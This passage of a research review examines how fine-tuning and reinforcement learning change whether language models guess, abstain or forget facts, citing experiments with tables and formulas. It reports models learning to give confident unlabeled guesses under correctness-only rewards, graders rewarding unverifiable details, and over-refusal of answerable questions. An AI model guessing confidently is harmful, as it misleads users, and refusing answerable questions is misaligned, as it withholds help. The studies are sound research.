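The prediction does less well when the number and type of names change together, if the published similarities are a fair measure of overlap. With an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an $S$ of at least 200,000. Ten thousand city-like names can't give more than 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they lowered scores by at most 4 points, against 10.3 for the city-like names. The similarities may not be a fair measure, because they come from the model's last layer and may include a component that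 all names share but recall doesn't use. Kaplan and colleagues call their account qualitative, and the experimental result doesn't depend on that account.

The experiment does not rule out a narrower habit. Training on names like Bergadena might teach the model to pick a country for anything that looks like a city name, while training on strings like Loc_fcfb46ee might teach it to do so only for similar strings. Such a habit would be hard to distinguish from interference, and Kaplan and colleagues accept that the explanations can be true together. But they have good evidence that a general habit of answering is not the main cause of forgetting.

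### Learning new facts with less damage

The same researchers tested two ways of preventing the loss. One is self-distillation, in which a model learns new material while staying close to an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on known facts for a single pass, so that it picked up the question format, and saved a frozen copy. Then they continued on the mixture of known and unfamiliar facts, minimizing

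$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} .$$

The first term is the usual penalty for failing to predict the training answers. The second penalizes the model when its next-word probabilities differ from the frozen copy's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With $\lambda = 1$, the model lost 2 points on known facts instead of about 15, and it still learned 93% of the unfamiliar facts, compared with 95% in ordinary training.

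This is more evidence against a general habit, since the model lost little despite getting the same training in answering questions it hadn't known. This evidence isn't decisive, because keeping the model close to its earlier outputs might suppress a habit as well as interference.

The other remedy is to freeze part of the model. Attention layers move information between words, while feed-forward layers store many of the model's facts. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers of the smallest model, it learned the question format and kept 93% accuracy on known facts, but it learned only 1% of the unfamiliar ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach the model a task but not the facts in the training data. In the larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, updating all the attention parameters still caused forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training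 to a single component of the attention layers.

They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. After five passes of ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level in any of the runs, but only 2.6 points below its starting level. With self-distillation, or with updates to the attention layers only, accuracy finished three or four points above its starting level. The test had 229 questions, so each is worth about 0.4 points and small differences mean little. Still, ordinary instruction data seems to do much less damage than thousands of isolated unfamiliar facts.

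### Overconfidence without fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can't be the only source of unfounded answers, because a model can be overconfident about unfamiliar subjects before fine-tuning. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. They then examined the models' predictions about 16,000 people absent from the training data.

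A model's best prediction for a stranger gives each employer a probability equal to its share of the whole population. Suppose there are five equally common employers. A model that gives each a 20% chance has an average loss of 1.61, where loss is the standard penalty for assigning a low probability to the truth. A model that gives one employer 60% and the others 10% each has an average loss of 1.94, because the employer it ranks highest is correct only one time in five. An average loss above 1.61 is therefore a sign of unjustified confidence.

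At first, the models in the study predicted roughly the population frequencies for everyone. As soon as they began to learn facts about particular people, their loss on unfamiliar people rose above what those frequencies would give. This overconfidence appeared even though no one had rewarded the models for attempting hard questions. They were still less confident about unfamiliar people than about people they had learned about, so a label could in principle be based on that difference. But these models had only 44 million parameters and no way to abstain, so the result is weak evidence of how often an assistant would guess.

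When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the models on new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people from the original training data didn't cause a collapse. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small network without any attention layers showed similar forgetting, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers. This agrees with the freezing experiment on Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model.

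The timing is less reassuring than in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, where a model trained only on unfamiliar facts still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly if training stopped early. The difference may be due to the tiny models or the artificial biographies, but it is a reason not to assume that early stopping will always work.

### Forgetting is different from guessing

All the losses in these fine-tuning experiments are of facts the model could produce beforehand. Gekhman and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model could answer correctly before fine-tuning. This includes both facts it has lost completely and facts it still stores but fails to produce. Kaplan and colleagues use much the same definition and mostly test HighlyKnown facts. Neither group tests whether fine-tuning makes a model more likely to attempt questions it could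 never answer correctly, such as the schoolteacher's birth year.

In Gekhman and colleagues' main experiments, the model never said "I don't know", so its attempt rate was 100% throughout. It had no reason to label its answers, since none of its training answers were labeled, and its label rate was effectively zero. Accuracy fell because the model could no longer answer some questions correctly, which raises $N$ in the formula for unlabeled falsehoods. This is a real harm, but it isn't evidence that the model became more willing to guess.

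One of their additional experiments did allow the model to abstain. They replaced the answers to the half of the training questions that were unfamiliar to the model with "I don't know". The shares below are percentages of all test questions.

| Answers to the unfamiliar half | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers, stopped early | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Real answers, 50 passes | 39 | 61 | 0 |
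| "I don't know", stopped early | 36 | 22 | 41 |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34 | 21 | 44 |

When trained on real answers to unfamiliar questions, the model attempted every question, even when training stopped before it had learned most of the unfamiliar facts. Its attempt rate therefore could not rise as it learned the rest. When trained to answer "I don't know" instead, it abstained on about two fifths of new questions and made far fewer errors, but its rate of right answers fell by about 7 points. So what a model learns to say about unfamiliar examples can carry over to new questions. Kang and colleagues (2024) found something similar in how fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions.

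These results are therefore weaker evidence of spillover than they first appear. They show that learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones, but a general habit of answering is unlikely to be the main cause. A habit of guessing could still develop without showing up in these tests. To detect it, researchers would have to start with a model that often abstains, as GPT-5-mini does on SimpleQA, and count how many of its abstentions turn into answers. They couldn't do this with a model fresh from pretraining because it has no established pattern of abstaining.

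### Do approximate tasks teach new facts?

Training on reconstructions could still cause forgetting as a side effect, but only if the reconstructions teach the model facts it didn't know. In the council notes example, if the training target is the original paragraph, it may contain a repair cost of £2.4 million that the notes left out. Supervised fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce that figure, although it has no way to work it out. Zou and colleagues used training data of this kind for restoring news articles.

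A reconstruction differs from an isolated question and answer, though, because most of the target's content is in the notes or follows from ordinary phrasing, so the model can do much of the task without memorizing anything. Only the names and figures missing from the notes resemble unfamiliar facts. They would tend to concern people and places with ordinary names, the kind of subject that caused the most interference in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. How much the model retains probably depends on how often it sees each text. Nobody seems to have measured this for reconstruction tasks, but the Alpaca result suggests a modest effect at most if facts are only incidental.

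The choice of targets matters too. A target stating that the notes don't include the cost teaches the model no new fact about the repair. A target that keeps its invented details vague and labels them as guesses teaches little or nothing new. A developer could also train on the model's own reconstructions, keeping those with good labels. The model already assigns that wording a high probability, so training on it should shift the model's outputs less than training on someone else's text would. Self-distillation has a similar aim, but the experiments above didn't test this approach.

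A developer can therefore train the model to produce labeled reconstructions while largely avoiding teaching it unfamiliar facts. That should reduce forgetting, but the model still practices guessing, because training rewards it for supplying details it doesn't know even when the reconstructions teach it no new facts.

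## What a model learns to do when it does not know

A model lacks information it needs both when it rebuilds a paragraph from notes and when it is asked for an obscure schoolteacher's birth year. If training on the first task teaches it one way to respond when it lacks information, it might respond the same way on the second. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, predicted what a model would learn from training examples it can't answer and tested the prediction on factual questions.

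### One fallback for every unfamiliar question

Suppose a training set lists a thousand little-known people with their correct birth years. Nothing from pretraining connects the names to the years, so the model would have to memorize each pair separately, which is slow. It can reduce its loss much sooner by learning what the answers have in common. They are all years, mostly in the nineteenth century, and none comes with a caveat. A model that has learned this pattern will give a plausible year, without a caveat, for any unfamiliar name.

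In slightly simplified notation, Kang and colleagues define this fallback response as

$$Q^{*} = \underset{Q}{\arg\min} \; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{i \in U} \ell(Q, s_i) .$$

Here $U$ is the set of unfamiliar examples, and $s_i$ is the target answer or reward used in training to judge the response to example $i$. $Q$ is a candidate probability distribution over responses that is the same for every question, and $\ell$ is its loss on one example. $Q^{*}$ is the candidate with the lowest average loss over the unfamiliar examples, which makes it the best possible blind guess. The hypothesis is that a model learns this blind guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it when a test question is unfamiliar.

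In supervised fine-tuning, a model that doesn't know the answers minimizes its loss by matching its probabilities to the proportions of the target answers in the unfamiliar examples. Suppose half of those examples have the answer B and half have C. Spreading probability evenly over A, B, C and D gives an average loss of 1.39. Putting half on B and half on C lowers it to 0.69, the lowest possible without knowing which answer is right. In reinforcement learning, the model learns to fall back on whichever response gets the highest average reward on unfamiliar examples.

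John Schulman conjectured that fine-tuning a model on unfamiliar facts teaches it to answer even when it doesn't know. This is one example of a fallback learned from unfamiliar examples. The model could equally learn to abstain, if abstaining is the response those examples share. Learning a fallback is different from interference between facts, which damages answers the model used to know.

### Tests with letters, trivia and rewards

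Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options, and TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. They counted an MMLU question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right letter less than about 70% probability, and a TriviaQA question as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. These definitions include many questions the model partly knew, so the researchers also tracked how behavior changed as test questions became less familiar.

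One experiment compared two models trained on different sets of MMLU questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were all B or C. Both models favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved toward an even spread over the four letters, and the second moved toward half B and half C, even on questions whose right answer was A or D.

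Three models were trained on TriviaQA with different target answers. The first, trained only on real answers, gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. The second had "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar examples. It gave that response more often as questions became less familiar, and still answered most familiar questions correctly. The third had just as many "I don't know" targets, but they were assigned without regard to what the model knew, and its abstentions did not vary with familiarity. So including enough "I don't know" targets did not make a model selective unless they were assigned to questions it couldn't answer.

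The reinforcement learning runs began with a model that already abstained about 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version but scored 0 in the other. A random guess on a four-option question scores −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. As the questions became less familiar, the model in the first version guessed at random more often, and the model in the second version abstained more often.

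On TriviaQA the incentive to guess was much weaker. A guess with a 1% chance of being right scores −2.95 points on average, compared with −3 for abstaining, but the model still learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. This result is closer to the worry about spillover than the experiments on learning new facts, where the model did not abstain to begin with. But here the reward applied to the factual questions themselves.

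### When the grader is the one guessing

The same thing can happen to a reward model, which developers train to score another model's responses when checking each one by hand would cost too much. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. If all the unfamiliar examples in the training data were correct answers, the reward model gave high scores to anything unfamiliar, and if they were all incorrect, it gave low scores.

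They then used reward models to train Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and plot summaries. One reward model was trained on text by GPT-3.5, which includes true statements that Llama 2 can't verify, and it scored unfamiliar material far too high. The other was trained on Llama 2's own attempts, where unfamiliar material is mostly wrong, and it didn't score that material too high.

| Share of stated facts that were true | Biographies | Plots |
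|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With the overestimating reward model | 53% | 54% |
| With the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

Two models were asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show. The supervised model said it was about a small yellow dog and his owner Jimmy, while the model trained with the cautious grader called it a series of short films featuring puppets.

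A developer who trains a model on approximate tasks will probably need a grader of this kind, because nobody can check thousands of reconstructions against originals that may no longer exist. If the grader is trained on high-scoring reconstructions full of unverifiable details, it may learn to reward such details in general. If the developer also used it on factual questions, it would directly reward invented birth years. A separate grader for factual questions, with access to the right answers, would avoid this.

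### If the unfamiliar examples carry labeled guesses

Kang and colleagues did not train a model on labeled guesses, but their hypothesis implies what such a model would learn. Suppose the target for every unfamiliar question is a sentence such as "She was probably born in the 1840s, but that is a guess." The model can't learn the right decade for each person, but it can easily learn the label, which is worded the same way each time. When it does not know, it would therefore give a plausible decade with a label.

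If only some of the training targets have labels, the model should learn to label about the same share of its answers to unfamiliar questions. In the earlier example, the model stated 54 falsehoods without a label on 400 unknown questions. After training on targets that always give an answer and label it 80% of the time, it should attempt all 400 and leave 80 answers unlabeled. At the same 90% error rate, 72 of those would be false, so training on mostly labeled guesses could still increase the number of unlabeled falsehoods.

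This prediction applies to training on factual questions. The researchers deliberately tested only on new questions from the same collection as the training examples, to separate unfamiliar content from an unfamiliar kind of request. They did not test whether a fallback learned on one kind of request carries over to another.

Training on both reconstructions and factual questions favors a separate fallback for each. Taken literally, the formula implies that a fallback learned on reconstructions should carry over to factual questions, since the blind guess ignores the question. But a model can easily tell a request to rebuild a paragraph from a request for a birth year, even when it knows neither answer. If half the unfamiliar examples in a training set are reconstructions with labeled guesses and half are factual questions answered "I don't know", a single fallback would have to split its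 probability between the two forms, at an average loss of 0.69 for the choice of form alone. A model that gives labeled guesses for reconstructions and abstains on factual questions can reduce that loss to zero.

If the training set leaves out the factual questions, the rule "give a labeled guess when you don't know" and the rule "give a labeled guess when asked to reconstruct something" produce the same responses on every training example, so the loss favors neither. Which rule the model ends up closer to depends on how it already represents ignorance and on what fine-tuning changes most easily.

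### How far a trained refusal reaches

Most evidence on transfer comes from the opposite kind of training, in which researchers teach a model to abstain. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning, a well-known method from 2023, in which a developer finds the questions that a model answers wrongly, then fine-tunes the model to answer them with "I don't know" or a similar refusal. The selective version of the TriviaQA experiment uses the same design.

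Fine-tuning a model to refuse some questions can make it refuse too many. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares ways of matching training answers to what a model already knows. On a benchmark with false premises and invented concepts, the variant that refused most often refused far more of the unanswerable questions than the others did. It also had the lowest precision, meaning a larger share of its refusals were for questions that had an answer.

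Learned fallbacks can also fail to carry over to new questions. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on real knowledge of the subject from errors that don't. Saying that a famous scientist was born in the city where she worked would be an error of the first kind. A LLaMA model trained to refuse 1,000 questions that had led to errors of the second kind refused 82% of new questions like them, but only 28% of questions where the error drew on real knowledge. Even when it was trained directly on questions where the error drew on real knowledge, it refused only 33% of new ones. The paper's explanation is that the model's internal states look alike when it knows nothing about a subject, but differ from subject to subject when it knows something. A fallback learned on questions about unknown schoolteachers might therefore not apply to an obscure fact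 about a prime minister.

A model can also learn to refuse only when instructed to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. If labeled guessing worked the same way, a model would give labeled guesses only when the prompt invited them.

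Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, compared a signal that a model already had with one that fine-tuning added, both for judging whether a passage contained the answer to a question. They averaged the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B over passages with the answer and over passages without it, and used the difference between the averages to score new passages. This method lost under 3 percentage points of accuracy on average when applied to other data sets. After they fine-tuned the model to make the same judgment, using small added weight matrices, it lost 22 points on other data sets. The signal from fine-tuning was much more specific to its training data than the one the model already had.

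These results suggest that what a model learns to do when it does not know an answer often does not extend far beyond the kind of question it was trained on. They are weaker evidence about guessing than about refusing, because pretrained models guess readily and developers add refusals afterwards. Training that weakens an added behavior could plausibly have a wider effect than training that builds one, since the model only has to return to what it did before, but none of these experiments tested that.

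### What happens inside a model that abstains

Researchers can look for parts of a model that act differently when it answers than when it abstains, then change those parts to see whether the behavior changes. As a model processes a question, it keeps a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and each layer adds to these numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Many of these patterns, known as features, respond to a recognizable subject or property.

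Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used this technique on Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?* They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, one feature was active on LeBron James and another on Wilson Brown, an invented player.

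They then made three changes to the smaller chat model, with 2 billion parameters, and asked it about unknown entities:

- Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost every time. It could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous player.
- Strengthening the known-entity feature made refusals slightly rarer. The model normally declined to say anything about Wilson Brown, but with this change it invented an answer.
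- Removing the model's ability to write the unknown-entity pattern into its internal state greatly reduced refusals.

Strengthening the unknown-entity feature also affected recall. Some attention components that normally collect facts from the position of the name attended to it less, even for entities the model knew. The changes were large, about twice the size of the model's normal internal state, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. So these features contribute to refusals but may not be the whole mechanism.

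The dictionary came from the version of Gemma without chat training, which suggests that chat training connected refusals to a signal that already existed. Further training could presumably weaken that connection without removing the signal. The model would then give a year for the schoolteacher even though the signal for an unfamiliar person was still active.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, seems to have a related mechanism, but in this one a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Features for familiar subjects suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes that it can't find such a person. When researchers strengthen the known-answer features, it names a sport, apparently at random. The "can't answer" features can also be suppressed without intervention. Andrej Karpathy, a computer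 scientist, has a name familiar enough to weaken them, and when asked for one of his papers, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Suppressing the known-answer features in that case eventually produced a refusal. As with Gemma, the changes had to be large, and some did not work as expected. For example, strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays.

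### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the decision in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first word. A model gives every possible next word a score, and some words typically begin an abstention. The measure is

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{commit}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x),$$

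the highest score among words that begin an answer minus the highest score among words that begin an abstention. A positive value means that the model is about to answer. The sign of $\Delta$ agreed with the full response 97.6% of the time.

For a randomly chosen pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, $\Delta$ is higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models distinguished the two kinds to some extent. But on average they were still about to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions.

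The researchers put an adjustable gate on every attention head and every feed-forward layer to find the components responsible. They set the gates to make $\Delta$ higher on answerable questions and lower on unanswerable ones, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them all shut. Components whose gates stayed shut despite the push to open them favored abstaining, and those whose gates stayed open despite the push to shut them favored answering. Typically, only about 5% of components did either. Those that favored answering tended to be in earlier layers, so a preference for answering built up first, and the later correction toward abstaining was often too weak to change the outcome.

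Amplifying each group by up to three times shifted errors from one kind to the other.

| | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answering components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstaining components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Removing the abstaining components moved models toward answering, mostly on borderline questions, and $\Delta$ still ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones about as well as before. Removing the answering components also led to more answers, because it erased much of the difference in how models treated the two kinds of question. A developer therefore couldn't stop a model from guessing just by weakening the components that favor an answer.

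Nguyen and colleagues find that the open models they studied answer by default, and that a late signal corrects this. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to decline by default until it recognizes the subject. Both accounts may be right, since they cover different models and questions and rely on different methods. Together they suggest that training on approximate tasks could do harm by weakening the late correction in the open models, or the default refusal in a model like Haiku.

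Neither account covers labeled guesses. The unanswerable questions in Nguyen and colleagues' tests had no definite answer or were missing a passage, whereas somebody could look up the schoolteacher's birth year. The first word of a response can also be a poor guide to whether the model is abstaining or answering. "I'm not sure, but probably 1846" starts like an abstention and "Probably 1846, though I'm guessing" starts like an answer, but both are labeled guesses.

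### A shared threshold or a separate route

Training on approximate tasks could reduce refusals in at least two ways. If the model uses the same confidence threshold for all requests, rewarding reconstructions might also lower the threshold for questions about birth years. Or the model might treat reconstruction as a different kind of task that doesn't require confidence in exact facts, so its threshold for factual questions might not change.

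A few findings suggest separate routes. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. An internal change made the models refuse more unanswerable questions but not requests to describe an image, although describing an image also involves judging what it shows. Reconstruction, like description, has no single right answer, and council notes rarely depend on whether the model recognizes a name.

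Other evidence suggests that different kinds of refusal are partly linked. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training models in two stages, one to refuse harmful requests and one to refuse questions they couldn't answer. Starting with harmful requests reduced general ability and the number of correct factual answers, while the reverse order largely preserved both. Training on one kind of refusal can therefore affect other responses. That experiment made models more cautious, though, so it doesn't show whether the effects of rewarding attempts would spread in the same way.

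Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, provide a way to measure the difference. They turned SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions and first had models answer without an option to abstain, which gave a confidence for each question. Then they repeated the questions with an abstention option and advice to use it when no answer was clearly correct. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. They fitted the chance of abstaining to the earlier confidence $c$, which apart from a small adjustment for difficulty amounts to

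$$\Pr(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_C c)}}, \qquad T = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_C} .$$

$T$ is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. For GPT-4o it was about 77%. The model shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, and near the threshold, each extra 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or wording did.

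Running this test before and after training on approximate tasks would distinguish a lower threshold for answering from inflated confidence. With GPT-4o's numbers, a model that is 50% confident in an answer has about a 79% chance of abstaining. If training lowered the threshold from 77% to 57%, that chance would fall to 58%. It would fall by the same amount if the threshold stayed at 77% and confidence rose from 50% to 70% without any new knowledge. The two changes would need different remedies, because inflated confidence would also make the model worse at deciding which answers to label.

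| After training on approximate tasks | Confidence on factual questions | Threshold on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | Unchanged | Lower |
| Separate route | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Inflated confidence | Higher, with no gain in accuracy | Unchanged |

Training might well change both a model's confidence and its rule for deciding when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal state of Gemma 3 27B along a direction linked to confidence, and the abstention rate ranged from 66.5% at one extreme of the intervention to 7.0% at the other. They attribute about 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule. The 67% is probably too high, because their measure of confidence in that analysis included the probability of choosing to abstain, which is close to the outcome itself. Confidence measured in the first round, when the model could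 not abstain, avoids this problem. Recording the confidence the model states in words would also help, since it predicted abstention independently, though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A test for spillover into unlabeled guesses would need two confidence thresholds, one for attempting an answer and a higher one for giving it without a label. If only the first threshold falls, the extra answers should be labeled. Unlabeled guesses increase if the second threshold also falls, or if the model's confidence rises above it.

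The internal experiments suggest a check that could be run before any training. A researcher could find the internal change that makes a model abstain on birth years and apply it when asking the model to rebuild the council notes. If the model then declines, the two tasks share at least part of a mechanism, and training on one is more likely to affect the other. Scorers would have to read each response to the end, because some of the models trained to refuse in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* declined a question and answered it in the same response.

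## What happens when reinforcement learning rewards every attempt

Reinforcement learning on math problems usually gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so it favors attempting every problem. Several groups have tested whether models trained this way also attempt other questions they should decline, including factual ones. These experiments come closest to testing for spillover, but they rewarded attempts without asking the models to label their guesses.

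### Fewer refusals after training on mathematics

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition problems from the DeepScaleR collection. Two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B), and two had already been trained to follow instructions (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). A right answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. The researchers instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, so abstaining was always an option.

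To measure refusals, they had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, alter competition problems so that they looked solvable but weren't. It deleted a necessary fact or made it vague, added an impossible condition, asked about something the problem never mentions, or removed the question. In one example they gave o3-mini, a runner's parents pledge $10 for the first kilometer of a race and double the amount for each further kilometer, but the altered version leaves out the length of the race. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and judged 87% of the alterations correct. The team named the set Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM) and kept 246 checked problems for testing.

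They also tested the models on 600 unanswerable word problems from an older set, UMWP, and on 1,032 unanswerable factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located.

Refusals fell for all four models on all three sets. Song and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards. Their headline drop of more than 80% must be relative, because the models' average refusal rates started at 20% or less. The models already answered most of these questions before training and answered nearly all of them afterwards.

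The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by SUM problems, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table shows refusal rates after ordinary training, then after training with this mixture.

| Model | UMWP (mathematics) | SUM (mathematics) | SelfAware (factual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
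| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

Both the loss of abstention and its repair therefore carried over to factual questions, although every training problem was mathematical. This is the best evidence that rewarding attempts on one kind of task can reduce abstention on another. But SelfAware questions have no known answer, unlike closed factual questions, so a model could learn to recognize unanswerable questions without getting better at recognizing when it doesn't know a fact.

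Song and colleagues conclude that the repair taught the models to reason about the limits of their knowledge, but the 99% in the table could instead reflect a broad new habit of refusing. All five of their tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question, even easy ones, would have scored 100% on SelfAware without losing points on the other tests.

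The mixture usually lowered accuracy on the answerable mathematics tests by 0 to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on a set of 40 competition problems. Replacing 1% of the training problems had little effect on refusals. Replacing half of them raised refusals further, but Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model didn't refuse reliably until 30% of the problems were replaced.

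### Other tests after reasoning training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss across a wider range of questions using *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark of more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 data sets. The questions include ones with false premises, missing details or no agreed answer. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. When the right response was to abstain, the reasoning models did so 24% less often on average.

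Those two models learned by imitating worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards. Tülu 3, a series of open models, provides a better test because its developers published a copy from each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during supervised fine-tuning and the next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of responses. It then fell during the last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and instructions that a program can check.

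AbstentionBench counts a response as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, which includes expressing uncertainty or adding caveats. Its grader might therefore count "probably the 1840s, but that is a guess" as an abstention. Some of the drop in abstention could come from models labeling fewer guesses rather than attempting more questions, and the published scores don't separate the two. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question, which is something like a label, but then left it out and gave the user a definite answer.

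Reasoning may be part of the cause, apart from any reward. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes related work by Yin and colleagues on models that invent tools or use unsuitable ones. Reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics made these errors more common, even though the training involved no tools. Prompting a model to reason, without this training, also made them more common. Researchers experimenting on approximate tasks should therefore compare models that reason for the same length, or they could mistake an effect of longer reasoning for an effect of the reward.

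*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that a model trained on mathematics with rewards only for correctness had confidence that differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points on SimpleQA, a set of closed factual questions. Without a matching figure from before the training, we can't tell how much of that gap the training caused.

### One update on a question the model can't answer

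The reason abstentions disappear is easiest to see in a single training step. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question and compares their rewards. Each response gets an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $m$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

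Suppose a developer trains directly on the schoolteacher's birth year and samples eight responses. One gives the right year by luck, five give wrong years and two say "I don't know". If a right answer scores one and every other response scores zero, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65, and the other seven responses get about −0.38 each. The last column of the table shows the advantages when a wrong answer loses a point and an abstention scores zero.

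| Response | Number in the group | Only right answers count | Errors lose a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year | 1 | +2.65 | +2.12 |
| Wrong year | 5 | −0.38 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | −0.38 | +0.71 |

Under the first rule, the update strongly reinforces the lucky guess and discourages abstaining exactly as much as guessing wrong. If every guess had been wrong, all eight rewards would have been equal and the update would have changed nothing. The rule therefore discourages abstaining whenever a guess succeeds and never encourages it. If each of the six guesses has a 10% chance of being right, at least one succeeds in about 47% of groups, so almost half of the updates discourage abstaining even though 90% of guesses are wrong.

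A grader that ignores labels can still discourage some of them. If the model opens with "Probably" mainly when it is less sure, those responses will be right less often than the ones in the same group without that opening. They will get lower advantages on average, so training will make the opening rarer. This effect doesn't apply to a label added after the answer, because the response is already right or wrong by then. All of this follows from the formula, but nobody appears to have measured it.

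Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, explain why confidence rises as well. (They introduce a training method called DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately.) With correctness-only rewards, training maximizes the total probability of right responses:

$$J = \sum_{y \in Y^{+}} \pi(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the question, $Y^{+}$ is the set of right responses and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$. The maximum is 1, and a model can reach it by putting all its probability on a single right response. Spreading the probability over several right responses scores just as well, so Ma and colleagues' claim that every optimal solution uses a single response is too strong. But every optimal solution gives abstentions a probability of zero, and nothing in the reward favors keeping any doubt.

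That can do harm only when the model sees questions it wasn't trained on. A model's preferences change gradually from one question to a similar one, even when the right answer changes abruptly. A model that has become almost certain of 1846 for one schoolteacher may be almost as certain of it for another with a similar name. Ma and colleagues argue that this is how confidence learned on training questions turns into confident errors on new ones.

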